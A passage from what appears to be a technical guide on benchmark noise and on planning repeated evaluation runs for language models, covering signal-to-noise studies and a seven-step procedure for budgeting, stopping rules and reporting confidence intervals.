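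They tested whether these measures predict how useful a benchmark is. Their data included small and larger models trained on the same 25 collections of text. For each benchmark, they calculated how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of the two larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this rate well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither measure did so alone.

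Using fewer questions sometimes improved the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU by this ratio and added them to a test one at a time, starting with the highest. A test with 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and correctly predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often. For AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, six subtasks did better than the full set by 5 points.

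They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because with 57 subjects, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7 on average, and of 10 or more about 8% of the time.

Changing how a benchmark measures success had a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues calculated how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On GSM8K, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0. If noise fell with the square root of the number of runs, averaging would take 34 times as many runs to achieve the same improvement. The small models also predicted the order of the larger ones in 77% of pairs, up from 46%. However, this measure doesn't test whether a model can produce a solution itself,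 and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Heineman and colleagues measured noise from changes during training, which running the same saved version again would not average away, so their results don't show how many repeated runs an evaluator can save. The signal also depends on which models they compared. A benchmark that separates small models well may be too easy for the strongest current models, and the ideal benchmark for those models may be too hard for small ones. Choosing subjects by how well they separate one group of models can overfit to that group, so an evaluator should check the choice on other models.

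Terminal-Bench uses a simpler rule and removes tasks that every model in the latest generation solves in all five attempts. Suppose every model always passes 20 out of 100 tasks. Removing those 20 makes both the gaps between models and the standard errors 25% larger in percentage points. The same number of runs therefore separates the models equally well, with 80 answers per run instead of 100. However, meeting a tolerance of 1 point on the new scale takes 56% more runs than on the old one.

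### A procedure for planning the runs

The example suite shows how to plan the runs for one model with a budget of 6,500.

1. **Decide what to estimate.** Choose between the fixed-benchmark and the population score, and between a precise average, equally precise scores, a ranking and a gain over an earlier model. Write down the weights, the tolerance and the settings before seeing any results. If the population score is the aim and $v_b/N_b$ is already too large, look for more questions before planning more runs.

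2. **Run a cheap pilot.** Two complete runs of the suite would cost 6,060 and use nearly the whole budget. It is better to repeat only part of the expensive benchmarks. For instance, do five runs of the competition problems, one run of the short questions with a second answer to a random 100 of them, and one run of the agent tasks with a second attempt at a random 25. This costs 3,875, and all the answers can count towards the final score. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes a similar approach, in which evaluators first measured how results changed between runs and then chose the smallest adequate number.

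3. **Check for faults and estimate the variances.** Look for missing or cut-off answers before treating variation as ordinary run noise. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and reviews any questions that still fail. Dekoninck and colleagues leave out a model if failures are too frequent, because they found that many retries can raise or lower its score. Then estimate each $w_b$ from the repeated questions. With 25 repeated agent tasks, the estimate would typically be off by about 30%, but the formula uses its square root, so the recommended number of runs would be off by only about 15%. Where several complete runs exist, compare the spread of their totals with the spread that $w_b$ implies, to detect errors shared by whole runs.

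4. **Divide the remaining budget.** For the most precise average, the formula gives 26.7 runs of the competition problems, 1.6 of the short questions and 2.0 of the agent tasks. In whole numbers, the evaluator could do 16, 2 and 2 runs or 33, 1 and 2. Both cost just under 6,500 and leave a standard error of 1.1 points. The first option makes better use of the pilot because it completes the second run of the short questions. For another aim, use its own division from the start. If one benchmark takes nearly all the money, consider a cheaper benchmark or a wider tolerance.

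5. **Fix the stopping rule.** Either complete the planned runs or stop at a chosen interval width, with a minimum and maximum number of runs. Never stop because of the score itself. When comparing models, apply the same rule to all of them, even if it gives them different numbers of runs. Add runs for close neighbours in a ranking only if the plan allows it, and give them to both models.

6. **Report enough for others to recalculate the intervals.** First average the attempts at each question and then average over questions, so that questions with extra attempts don't count more. Give the number of questions, runs and failed answers for each model and benchmark, with $w_b$, the cost and the type of interval. For the population score, Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each chosen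 question together, and recalculating the score many times. The middle 95% of those scores form the interval. Indeed suggests three or five runs per question where the budget allows. For a comparison, calculate the interval from the paired differences instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

7. **Keep the individual answers.** Later evaluators can use them to estimate variances without another pilot. Terminal-Bench gives each task its own version number, so that after an update evaluators can reuse earlier attempts at unchanged tasks. This works only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. Version 4.0 also changed the computing resources available to agents, so they had to run the tasks again.
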